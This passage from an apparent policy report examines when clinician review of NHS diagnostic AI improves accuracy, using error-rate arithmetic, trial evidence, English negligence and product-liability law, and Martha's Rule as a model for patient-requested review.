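| 10% | 40 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 13 more |
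| 2% | 8 of 20 | about 29 of 980 | about 21 fewer |
| 20%, if patients' requests pick out doubtful cases | 80 of 200 | 24 of 800 | 56 more |

The reviewers are equally good in every row. When e is 2%, they make the results worse because they have only 20 errors to find and 980 right answers they could wrongly change. With these values of d and f, review stops helping when e falls below f ÷ (d + f), which is about 7%. If a hospital installs more accurate software, the same clinicians may go from reducing errors to adding them.

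With the software's marks on screen, the NHS breast screening readers found close to 40% of the cancers it had not marked, so a d of 40% is realistic for at least one task. If d rose to the 71% they found without the software and f stayed at 3%, review would help whenever more than about 4% of recommendations were wrong.

But f might not stay at 3%. A radiologist who sees the label "normal" is less likely to spot a tumour (d), and also less likely to mistake a harmless shadow for one (f). The break-even point depends on the ratio of f to d, so if the label halves both, review helps in the same circumstances as before but achieves half as much. If a radiologist accepts every label, d and f are both zero, and the review takes time without changing any result.

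The condition is harder to meet when there are many possible answers. If Hanif's app suggests indigestion and a doctor rejects that diagnosis, she still has to work out that he has appendicitis rather than a kidney stone. In such cases, d is the chance that the reviewer replaces a wrong answer with the right one, which is lower than the chance that she notices something is wrong.

### When a missed cancer counts for more

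So far, every error has counted equally, but Dennis would not see them as equal. A reviewer who corrects a wrong "benign" label finds a cancer, while wrongly overriding a correct one means that somebody with a harmless mole has to see a dermatologist.

Let a missed cancer be as bad as *w* needless referrals. Reviewing benign labels is then worthwhile if

e × d × w > (1 − e) × f

When 2% of the labels are wrong, 1,000 reviews find 8 cancers and cause about 29 needless referrals, so review is worthwhile if finding one cancer justifies more than about 3.7 needless referrals (w > 3.7). Most people would probably set w much higher, since a needless referral means a day off work, some worry and perhaps a small scar, while a late diagnosis of melanoma can be fatal. Review therefore seems worthwhile here even though it makes accuracy worse.

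However, weighting doesn't justify every review. If only one benign label in 1,000 were wrong, 10,000 reviews would find 4 cancers and cause about 300 needless referrals, or 75 for each cancer. Some patients would still accept that, but the referrals take up appointments that other people need.

The weighting works the other way when a clinician reviews lesions that the software has labelled as cancer. Suppose 800 of 1,000 such lesions are harmless. With the same d and f, the reviewer spares 320 people a needless referral but dismisses 6 of the 200 cancers. The review greatly improves accuracy, but it does more harm than good if a missed cancer is worse than about 53 needless referrals.

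When DERM is used autonomously, dermatologists check the lesions it flags but not the ones it clears. This is practical because someone has to decide on treatment when a lesion is labelled as cancer. But anyone who cares much more about missed cancers than about needless referrals has a stronger reason to want the cleared lesions checked.

The value of w depends on the patient's preferences, so it can't be determined from a scan. A hospital has to choose one value for everybody when it decides which cases to review routinely, but a right to request a review lets patients who fear a missed cancer more than an extra appointment act on that preference.

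### How often do clinicians overrule software that is right?

A hospital can easily count how often its clinicians reject the software's answer, but to count how many of those rejections were mistakes, it also has to find out whether the answer was correct in each case.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracked over 100,000 scans as a US-approved product for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, spread through a hospital system. When the software predicted no embolism, the nearly 400 radiologists overrode it about 3% of the time, so the rate of wrongful overrides cannot have been much higher than that.

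Some of the overrides were probably wrong. Where radiologists had diagnosed an embolism against the software's advice, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days led both to agree that there was none. Radiologists overrode about 30 of every 1,000 negative results, so if that share held for all such overrides, about 16 would be wrong and at most 14 would be right. But only some patients have a follow-up scan, and a clot can dissolve with treatment, so the true number of wrong overrides may be lower. Even if half the overrides were wrong, review could still benefit patients overall because an untreated embolism can kill, although unnecessary blood-thinning drugs can also cause serious bleeding.

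Radiologists were much more willing to reject the software's alarms. At first they rejected 30% of the embolisms it flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the software was usually right and stopped overriding it wrongly, or started checking it less carefully. Deaths did not change, which fits either explanation, since few deaths would depend on these disagreements.

Reviewers also varied widely around the average. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged embolisms, while others accepted nearly all. Whether a review changes a patient's result may therefore depend heavily on who does it.

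Researchers can tell corrections from wrongful overrides if they know the right diagnosis and ask clinicians for their own answer before and after they see the AI's answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies with this design. In one, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of bowel growths.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* used a similar sequence for 1,300 assessments of images taken inside the ear. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 assessments. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these, and their final diagnosis was right in 96% of those cases. They rejected the AI's answer in the other 104, and their final diagnosis was right in 33 (32%).

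The AI may also have been wrong in some of the remaining 71 rejections, so not all of them were wrongful overrides. In 33 assessments, clinicians started with a correct diagnosis that matched the AI's and then abandoned it, which is harder to explain. These losses cancel out the 33 successful rejections, so the clinicians probably added little or nothing to what the AI would have achieved alone.

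Experience helped doctors choose when to disagree with the AI. Otology professors were right in 11 of the 26 assessments where they rejected its answer, senior trainees in 14 of 30, and junior trainees in only 8 of 48. A hospital that gives reviews to its most junior doctors could easily end up with more wrong overrides than correct ones.

### Clinicians with AI compared with AI alone

The ear study shows why it matters what a review is compared with. With the AI's help, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors and made 46 new ones, which is a good reason to give them the software. But Dennis already has the software's answer, so the relevant comparison for him is between the software alone and the software plus a clinician.

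Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports these differences in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People working with AI were 0.64 above people alone and 0.23 below the better of people or AI alone.

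The most important factor was whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people were better, working with the AI improved on their performance alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. This fits the condition, because a stronger AI leaves fewer errors for a person to correct and more right answers to overturn.

The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled came out between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract on The Living Library, so they mostly predate today's language models. Later medical trials show a similar pattern. In a trial Ethan Goh and colleagues reported in 2024, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than either group. A year later, the same team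 found that GPT-4 helped doctors manage patients' care, although they took longer. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews these trials, notes that the doctors did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* tested clinicians on difficult kidney cases. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone achieved 77.1%. AI rarely led clinicians to abandon a right answer, so most of the gap between clinicians using AI and GPT-5 alone came from correct suggestions the clinicians did not take. If the suggestions were as good as GPT-5's own answers, clinicians must have been wrong in at least a quarter of the cases the AI got right, far above the 3% in the worked example.

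The gap may not be this large in Ruth's review. Clinicians in the kidney trial were answering an open question and could use a suggestion, whereas a radiologist reviewing a "normal" label starts from a definite answer and needs a reason to reject it.

#### Does it help to decide before seeing the AI's answer?

An independent review should protect patients from automation bias, but it may be less accurate than a review that starts from the AI's opinion. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own opinion before seeing it scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75%, and AI alone scored 87%.

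Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and the next steps in care by 8.9 percentage points (confidence interval 1.1 to 16), probably because the AI was usually right. Anchoring on an answer that is usually right improves average performance, even though it makes the remaining errors harder to catch.

However, if a patient asks for a review because something seems wrong, and she is right, her case is among those errors and she needs a reviewer who has not already accepted the AI's answer. Independent review therefore makes more sense for doubtful cases than as a routine for everyone.

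#### What to do next

Clinicians may have more to contribute to choosing a treatment or test, which involves more than naming the disease. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) compared doctors' plans with clinical guidelines. The plans followed 50.5% of the relevant guidance at first and 70.0% after the doctors had reviewed the AI's recommendations. The first figure is low partly because doctors write short notes and leave out steps that a guideline lists.

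The doctors mostly added useful tests, treatments and referrals that the AI had suggested, but they did not simply copy its advice. One doctor rejected a recommendation to start a thyroid drug before a test had confirmed the need for it. Earlier research cited in the paper found that language models recommend more tests and referrals than the treating doctors, at a higher projected cost. It also found that clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI. A reviewer may help the patient by cancelling an unnecessary scan, even if the diagnosis stays the same.

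### Software that beats generalists

In October 2026, *Science* published a test in which Microsoft's MAI-DxO did far better than doctors. The system simulates a panel of clinicians who decide together which questions to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the research, explains that the test turns 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with very little information and has to request the rest. A program called the Gatekeeper supplies the findings and makes up plausible results for tests that the original case report did not mention.

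EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of these complex cases. Doctors found it in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they could not. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

The doctors were generalists working alone. In a hospital, they would refer many such patients to specialists or discuss them with colleagues, but Microsoft did not test specialist teams. The patients were simulated, so the study did not measure whether anyone would have received better treatment.

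The study's more important limit for a right to review is that the doctors never reviewed MAI-DxO's answers. It measured the AI's error rate (e), which was 17% on the complex cases, but not the share of wrong answers reviewers would correct (d) or the share of right answers they would overturn (f). If reviewers overturned 3% of the right answers, they would need to correct only about 15% of the wrong ones for accuracy to rise. If they overturned 20%, they would need to correct about 98%. A generalist who solves about a third of these cases alone would struggle to correct that many.

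Review may not help even when an AI makes many errors. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for doctors. The model made many errors, but doctors who are wrong in 45% of cases may not be able to correct them. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, pointed out to the Science Media Centre that the task was to offer a second opinion on the written record, not to make decisions in real time.

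In Microsoft's next study, real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those doctors make independently. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the aim is to test how well it sorts patients in emergency waiting rooms, which is close to what Hanif's app does. Cases where MAI-DxO and the doctors disagree could show which of the software's errors a doctor would have caught.

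### A trial in which radiologists kept a role

Breast screening has produced much stronger evidence from real patients. In January 2026, Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. In the other group, two radiologists read the mammograms without AI.

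Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, with no more false alarms. Cancers found between screening rounds were 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference could be due to chance. In interim results, AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial supports replacing the second radiologist with software for most women. It does not show that the remaining radiologist improves on the software, because no group had software alone. She may have caught cancers that the software missed, spared women needless tests by dismissing its false alarms, or occasionally dismissed a real cancer, and the results do not separate these effects. Still, a hospital that removed her would replace an arrangement that works well with one that the trial did not test.

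### Can patients tell when their result is wrong?

Review on request did best in the worked example because 20% of the requests were assumed to concern a wrong recommendation. The trials of clinicians and AI provide no evidence for that figure, because they used written cases and stored images, which cannot show whether a patient would have doubted the result.

The assumption also requires patients with wrong results to be much more likely than others to ask for a review. Suppose software discharges 1,000 people, 20 of them wrongly, and 50 ask for a review. For 20% of the requests to come from people wrongly discharged, 10 of those 20 people would have to ask, compared with 40 of the 980 correctly discharged, which would make the first group about 12 times as likely to ask. They would still have to be nearly four times as likely to ask for their share of requests to reach 7%, the level at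 which review begins to improve accuracy.

Whether patients can do that probably depends on the disease. Hanif can feel his pain getting worse and moving to the right. Dennis may notice that his mole has bled, but an early melanoma can look and feel like any other mole. Ruth cannot see the shadow behind her heart, and her cough would feel much the same whether it came from a tumour or a lingering infection. Requests from patients who are merely anxious would bring the error rate closer to the average. But a request can also raise d by giving new information, such as that the mole has bled.

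A hospital could find out whether AI errors are more common among patients who request a review by also reviewing a random sample of other patients' results. It would need biopsies or later follow-up to establish whether the AI or the reviewer was right. Counting how often reviewers change a result would not be enough, because a doctor may be more willing to refer a worried patient even when the original result was correct.

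Even well-targeted reviews can do harm by giving false reassurance. If 200 of 1,000 requests concern wrong all-clears and reviewers correct 80, the other 120 people now have a second all-clear, this time from a clinician. Someone who was watching a mole closely may stop. The reviewer should repeat the advice on what to watch for and tell the patient they can come back if the mole changes.

### What review can give besides accuracy

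Patients value a clinician's involvement, but they value accuracy at least as much. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, people chose between descriptions of medical visits. They were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if it included a clinician. AI that performed as well as a general practitioner raised the likelihood by 19 points, AI at specialist level by 25, and AI better than a specialist by 33. Many of these people might therefore be unhappy with a reviewer who made their results less reliable.

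A clinician's review can help even if the clinician is no better a judge than the software. The clinician can explain the result, check whether the patient has understood the advice, and notice that the record contains someone else's photograph. The clinician can also listen to the patient, which matters to some people whatever the outcome. If a patient's doubts lead the clinician to a fault in the software, other patients benefit too.

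She can provide much of this without replacing the software's judgement with her own. If Dennis says his mole has bled, a dermatologist can examine him in person, or ask a nurse to take a new photograph and run the software again, even if she is worse than the software at judging the old photograph.

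## Who answers for the decision after a clinician has reviewed it?

Suppose a radiologist reviews Ruth's chest X-ray, accepts the software's "normal" label and misses a tumour. If the delayed diagnosis harms Ruth, she will most likely claim compensation from the hospital trust. The radiologist may also have to justify his decision to the General Medical Council (GMC). The software company is the hardest of the three to hold responsible, partly because a clinician reviewed the software's result.

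English courts have not yet settled how the law applies when a clinician has reviewed an AI recommendation. The fullest guidance comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. In summer 2026 it published the final version of its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues). The statement does not bind courts, as Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains, but judges may well find it persuasive. Its main conclusion is that judges can adapt existing law to AI case by case.

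### Following wrong advice

To win a negligence claim, Ruth must prove that the radiologist failed to take reasonable care and that this harmed her. The missed tumour does not prove carelessness by itself. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts their actions as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. Mr Bolam suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy given without a relaxant drug. He lost because responsible doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use one.

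In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that the professional opinion supporting a clinician's conduct must also have a logical basis. If radiologists routinely spent only five seconds on any X-ray labelled normal, *Bolam* alone might seem to protect them. Under *Bolitho*, a judge could reject the practice as illogical if five seconds was too short to find a tumour.

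The taskforce expects courts to keep using these tests. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that reasonable care depends on the profession, the task and the situation. Professionals who do not understand a tool well enough, or do not oversee its output properly, risk being found negligent. Ruth's radiologist would therefore have a weak defence if he had relied on the label and barely looked at the image. His defence would be much stronger if the shadow was so faint that many careful radiologists would have missed it.

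The *Bolam* test may protect a clinician reviewing a diagnosis less than it protects one choosing a treatment. Barristers at Outer Temple Chambers say courts are increasingly willing to bypass the test in cases of "pure diagnosis". In *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), a pathologist had reported a melanoma on a patient's foot as a harmless ulcer. The judge doubted that *Bolam* suited a question with one right answer, and found the pathologist negligent even though an expert had defended the mistake.

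### Rejecting right advice

If the software had flagged Ruth's X-ray and the radiologist had dismissed the flag, he would not have been negligent just because the software was right. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that courts should ask what a human clinician could reasonably understand and act on. In her view, software's higher average accuracy does not oblige doctors to defer to it. She would impose a duty to use or follow AI only where a responsible institution has endorsed the system and the doctor knows enough about the system and the particular output to make an informed judgement.

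Clinicians could also be liable for not using AI. The American law professor Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would require the use of diagnostic technology in some fields once it had been shown to outperform doctors. The taskforce accepts that a radiologist could be negligent for not using an effective cancer detection system if there was no logical reason to leave it switched off.

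A doctor can use a system without obeying it, and Berz's position seems right for a single disagreement, because an average does little to explain why the software flagged a particular image. But a doctor who dismisses a warning should still have a reason. In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), a GP did not send a man with a head injury back to hospital. The court found the GP negligent despite expert evidence supporting him, because even a small risk of such serious harm made it illogical not to refer the man. A radiologist who dismissed a lung cancer flag without explanation, when a CT scan could have settled the doubt, might be found negligent for the same reason.

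### Claims against the software company

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim for injuries from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless (*strict liability*). The Act mainly covers physical goods, so software supplied by itself probably falls outside it. Clyde & Co suggest that a chatbot may not be a product but that radiology equipment with AI built in might be. Ruth's claim could therefore depend on whether the hospital got the software inside its X-ray machine or through an online subscription, even though the harm would be the same.

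Even if the Act applied, a wrong answer would not necessarily be a defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. Software that wrongly clears two X-rays in every 1,000 might be safer than most radiologists and still miss Ruth's tumour. Outer Temple Chambers add that developers can use the clinician's judgement as a "firewall". If a company sells its software as decision support and clearly warns that a professional must supervise it, a court may find the software safe when used that way.

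Ruth could instead accuse the company of negligence. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports the taskforce's view that a developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. The NHS mammogram readers' results could help her because they suggest that a company cannot safely assume a radiologist will catch everything its product misses.

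The patient would still find it difficult to prove that the company designed or tested its software carelessly, because the company holds most of the evidence. Under the principle of *claimant benevolence*, a court can judge her evidence generously if the defendant's own breach made her case harder to prove. The taskforce thinks this could apply where a developer should have recorded the software's inputs but did not. Expert witnesses may also be able to fill gaps in the evidence by running experiments on the system.

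A clinician's involvement also affects the company's liability. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes when operating autonomously. DERM's maker therefore probably faces more legal risk over Dennis's discharge than it would if a dermatologist had read his photographs. A hospital that adds a second read may protect both patients and the company while taking on more of the legal risk itself.

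### The liability sink

Critics say this arrangement turns clinicians into *liability sinks*, people who bear the legal blame for an AI system's errors without having had the means to prevent them. The hospital chooses the software and the company controls how it works, but the clinician makes the last decision before the patient is harmed, and so is the obvious person for the patient to blame.

In June 2026, the Medical Protection Society, which supports and indemnifies more than 300,000 health professionals in several countries, argued in *Closing the AI liability gap* that doctors risk a negligence claim if they reject good AI advice and become the obvious target if they follow bad advice. It wants Parliament to treat AI systems as products subject to strict liability, so that developers share the cost of harm from defective software. A related white paper, *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*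 (2025) by Lawton, Porter and Habli, recommended that AI tools give clinicians information rather than recommendations, which Medical Protection sees as a way to reduce the risk until the law changes.

The report illustrates the problem with two invented cases. In one, a GP follows software that wrongly advises a higher dose of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, and the patient needs surgery for a severe bleed. In the other, which closely resembles Ruth's, a radiologist reassured by AI misses a man's lung cancer.

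Both doctors had a chance to catch the error. The GP's patient had recently had diarrhoea and vomiting, which can alter the effect of warfarin, and a later look at the man's X-ray revealed an abnormality that should have prompted further investigation. Medical Protection accepts that the doctors would bear some responsibility. Its case for sharing the blame is still strong, because doctors' ability to catch errors also depends on their working conditions. A hospital that shows radiologists the AI's label first and gives them seconds per image contributes to the errors they miss.

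The financial part of the argument is weaker for NHS staff. When a patient sues over NHS hospital care, the trust is normally the defendant and a state scheme pays. NHS Resolution (2026) confirmed that its schemes cover care involving AI, including pilot projects that treat NHS patients and employees who use AI in unapproved ways while diagnosing or treating NHS patients. The schemes do not cover the defence of criminal charges for gross negligence. For most NHS doctors, the main threats are an investigation and damage to their reputation. Doctors in private practice have to arrange their own cover.

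NHS Resolution also tells clinicians to "always" check an AI result before making a clinical decision. This advice fits Ruth's case better than Dennis's, where lawyers would instead examine how the trust chose, tested and ran the service. NICE's conditional approval of DERM would help the trust, since courts often treat NICE guidance as evidence of reasonable practice. But if Dennis had dark skin and the trust had ignored the national advice to have a professional read his photographs, its decision would be hard to defend.

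The GMC can investigate whether a doctor met its standards, but it does not award compensation. Its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* says doctors are responsible "for the decisions they take" when they use AI. A doctor must therefore be able to justify relying on the software, though this does not necessarily make her responsible for a hidden fault in it. Regulators have received few complaints involving AI so far. Patient Safety Learning reports that the GMC received six complaints about five doctors in the first half of 2026, and that two complaints from 2025 led to investigations. These figures may understate the problem, because patients who do not know AI was involved are unlikely to mention it in a complaint.

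### Whether the law should change

Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that, in every group that responded to the National Commission's call for evidence, between 77% and 88% said the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. The *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record that the commissioners agreed unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adopting AI.

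The Commission's final report recognised the risk of clinicians becoming "liability sinks", who are held liable for an AI system's errors, and said that professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. The Commission relied on contracts to address this and made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. Sarah Townley, deputy medical director at Medical Protection, called that omission "disappointing" in Healthcare Management's article *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*.

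Contracts can be a good way to allocate liability if the hospital has enough bargaining power. NHS Resolution advises organisations to require manufacturers to hold adequate indemnity cover and to agree in advance how the organisation would recover its costs after a claim. However, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A contract that leaves the risk with the hospital would not encourage the developer to make safer software.

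The National Commission may have held back partly because the Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform, was already reviewing product liability. The Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. Its paper, *Product liability*, provisionally proposes to count software and AI systems as products. Under the proposals, if proving a defect was exceptionally difficult, a court could presume one unless the company showed otherwise. The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act for the law to change.

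The law will probably change sooner in Northern Ireland. Medical Protection expects the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, to apply there from 9 December 2026. A patient there could then have a claim against a developer that a patient in England would not have.

### What blame does to a reviewer

Fear of blame can make a reviewer more careful, but it can also lead her to choose whichever answer is easiest to defend. In a 2021 American experiment, the legal scholars Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice did not similarly improve their judgement of the doctor.

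Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked people to act as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. These mock jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI system had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. English judges decide negligence claims without juries and rely heavily on expert witnesses, so they may react differently. Neither experiment tested how clinicians respond to the threat of a claim.

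A simple calculation shows how such judgements could affect a radiologist's decisions. Suppose she estimates that the chance of cancer is *p*, after taking the software's label into account. Let *M* be the trouble she would face for missing a cancer and *N* the trouble she would face for ordering a needless scan. To protect herself, she should order the scan if

p > N ÷ (M + N)

Suppose a missed cancer would be 20 times as bad for a clinician as an unnecessary scan. She should then order a scan whenever the chance of cancer is above about 5%. If a "normal" label from the AI would make a missed cancer easier to excuse, and so half as bad for her, the threshold rises to about 9%. If she would be dismissing an AI warning, and a missed cancer would be twice as bad for her, it falls to about 2%. With a 4% chance of cancer, she would order a scan after a warning but not after a "normal" label,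 although the risk to the patient is the same.

The risk of blame therefore probably leads clinicians to agree with the AI's warnings to protect themselves. Fear of legal claims could be one reason the radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study came to reject fewer of the software's alarms. When the AI's label is reassuring, clinicians are more likely to override it defensively by ordering extra scans and referrals, because a patient is much less likely to sue over a needless test than a missed cancer.

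Clinicians are more likely to review AI recommendations carefully if their liability depends on how they reviewed them as well as on the outcome. NHS Resolution expects disputes about whether a clinician relied on AI appropriately or failed to apply her own judgement. A radiologist who records her opinion before seeing the AI's label would have good evidence that she used her own judgement. Clyde & Co advise clinicians who consult chatbots to record the prompt, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Even at one minute each, writing such notes for 50 images would take a radiologist 50 minutes. Without that time, she might paste the same sentence into every report, which would be weak evidence that she had considered each image herself.

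The information a patient gives when requesting a review affects how well the reviewer can defend the decision. If Ruth's second reviewer also calls the X-ray normal, he can point out that a colleague and the software agreed with him. But if Ruth told him she was now coughing up blood and he ignored it, their agreement would be a poor defence, because neither the colleague nor the software had that information.

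### What a harmed patient can claim

Ruth's best claim is against the trust. It is liable for its employees' negligence, and it also owes patients a *non-delegable duty*, which it cannot hand over to someone else. In an example from the taskforce, an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool from a developer and the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect was the developer's fault, because diagnosis is part of the care the trust has taken on.

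This does not guarantee compensation for every AI error. If the radiologist reasonably relied on a wrong label, Clyde & Co expect the defence to argue that he did not breach his duty, so the claim against him should fail. If the trust and developer had also taken reasonable care, Ruth would probably have no negligence claim. She would then have to rely on product liability law, which may not cover the software.

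Hanif's claim would not depend on whether a clinician reviewed his answers. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He left and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held the trust liable for the misleading information. An NHS body could face a similar claim if its carelessness led its app to tell Hanif to stay at home with appendicitis.

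Patients must also prove that proper care would probably have prevented the harm, which defeats many claims about late diagnosis. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a GP wrongly told a man that a lump was benign. The delay in diagnosing his cancer cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%, but he lost because he would probably not have survived that long even with a prompt diagnosis. If prompt treatment would have given Ruth a 60% chance of cure and the delay reduced it to 30%, she could claim for losing the cure. If her chance had been 40% at the start, she could not claim for that loss, however careless the review, but she might still recover something for extra pain or treatment that the delay caused.

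If both the trust and the developer are liable for the same harm, Ruth can recover the full amount from either. Suppose a court awards her £300,000 and finds the developer 40% responsible. The trust could pay her in full and then claim £120,000 from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, unless it had given up that right in a contract.

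## What would a working right to review require of the NHS?

Ruth can claim compensation only after a delay has harmed her. A review could help her earlier, while a tumour is still treatable. For that to happen, she has to learn that software read her X-ray and find a way to request a review. A competent reviewer has to act in time, work from the original image and form a view before seeing the AI's answer. The reviewer also needs the authority to order a scan, and the hospital has to give Ruth its reasons and keep a record it can learn from.

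A failure at any one of these points can make the others useless. Even an excellent dermatologist can't help Dennis if he doesn't know he can ask for one. Martha's Rule, which offers hospital inpatients an urgent review by a separate team, already meets many of these requirements for a different group of patients.

### Martha's Rule

Patients, relatives and staff can phone for the urgent review when they think the care team is not responding to a patient's deterioration. Staff also ask inpatients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse, and act on the answers in a structured way. The scheme started at 143 hospital sites in May 2024 and began to spread to all other acute sites in April 2025, although some hospitals have so far introduced it only on certain wards.

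Hospitals received 16,160 calls between September 2024 and May 2026, according to NHS England's *Martha’s Rule*. Of these, 4,986 (31%) were about acute deterioration, and 2,965 of those led to a change in treatment. In 664 cases the change was a move to intensive care, a specialist or another higher level of care. Staff dealt with clinical problems such as late tests or medicines after 4,208 of the other calls, and with communication or discharge problems after 4,107.

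The most relevant figure for AI concerns the early warning score, a simple form of clinical decision support. Nurses add up points for measurements such as heart rate and temperature to spot patients who are getting worse. In the year to May 2026, the score would not have triggered a review in 82% of the calls about deterioration, yet 69% of those calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment. So patients and families seem to notice things that a formula does not capture. But the figures have no comparison group, so some of these patients might have received the same treatment without a call. The NIHR Patient Safety Research Collaborations' *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation*, now under way, should help establish whether the scheme reduces deterioration in all groups of patients.

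Relatives and carers made 72% of the calls up to March 2026 and patients only 14%, according to NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026). About 29% of calls from relatives and 20% of calls from patients concerned acute deterioration, compared with 60% of calls from staff.

Martha's Rule also provides some evidence about the fear that only confident patients would use a right to review. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports that 32% of 2,047 people surveyed in September 2025 had heard of the scheme, and that people with a higher education were four times as likely to know of it. The survey was part of an independent evaluation that also studied three hospital trusts in depth. The evaluation, the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes' *Martha’s Rule in Action* (2026), found barriers for isolated people,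 people with disabilities or poor literacy, and people from ethnic minorities.

Patients from the poorest fifth of areas accounted for 25.8% of the calls about deterioration and 21.3% of hospital care episodes. This does not prove that access is fair, because poorer patients may deteriorate more often. But it suggests that ward posters and staff who mention the scheme can reach people who have never read about it in the news.

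Publicity can bring a review service calls it isn't meant to handle. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous critical care nurse says her trust had run a service similar to Martha's Rule for years and typically received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people with a real worry about a patient's condition. As Martha's Rule became better known, more people rang about complaints and waiting times. A phone line for AI reviews would attract such calls too, so the staff who answer it need somewhere to refer these callers.

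The NHS plans to extend the scheme to all accident and emergency (A&E) departments by March 2028. A pilot in seven trusts needed no extra clinical staff, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). But the pilot received only 69 calls in about half a year, or roughly ten per trust, so it is weak evidence of how many staff a busier service would need.

#### Where the likeness ends

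Ruth and Dennis want a second opinion, but NHS England tells patients that Martha's Rule "is not a second opinion". Someone who calls under Martha's Rule is worried about a patient's current condition, and the reviewer can examine the patient at the bedside. Ruth and Dennis are at home and feel much the same, but each has a result that may be wrong. They won't see a poster on a ward, and they have no care team to speak to first.

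Martha's Rule also relies on critical care teams that hospitals already have and that respond to emergencies at all hours, whereas the radiologists and dermatologists who would review AI recommendations have long lists of other patients. Reviewers under Martha's Rule do not have to form a view before reading a colleague's notes, a precaution that matters less when they can examine the patient.

### Telling patients and taking their requests

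Dennis's letter could give him the information he needs in three sentences: "Software assessed the photographs of your mole. No doctor has looked at them. If you would like a dermatologist to do so, ring this number."

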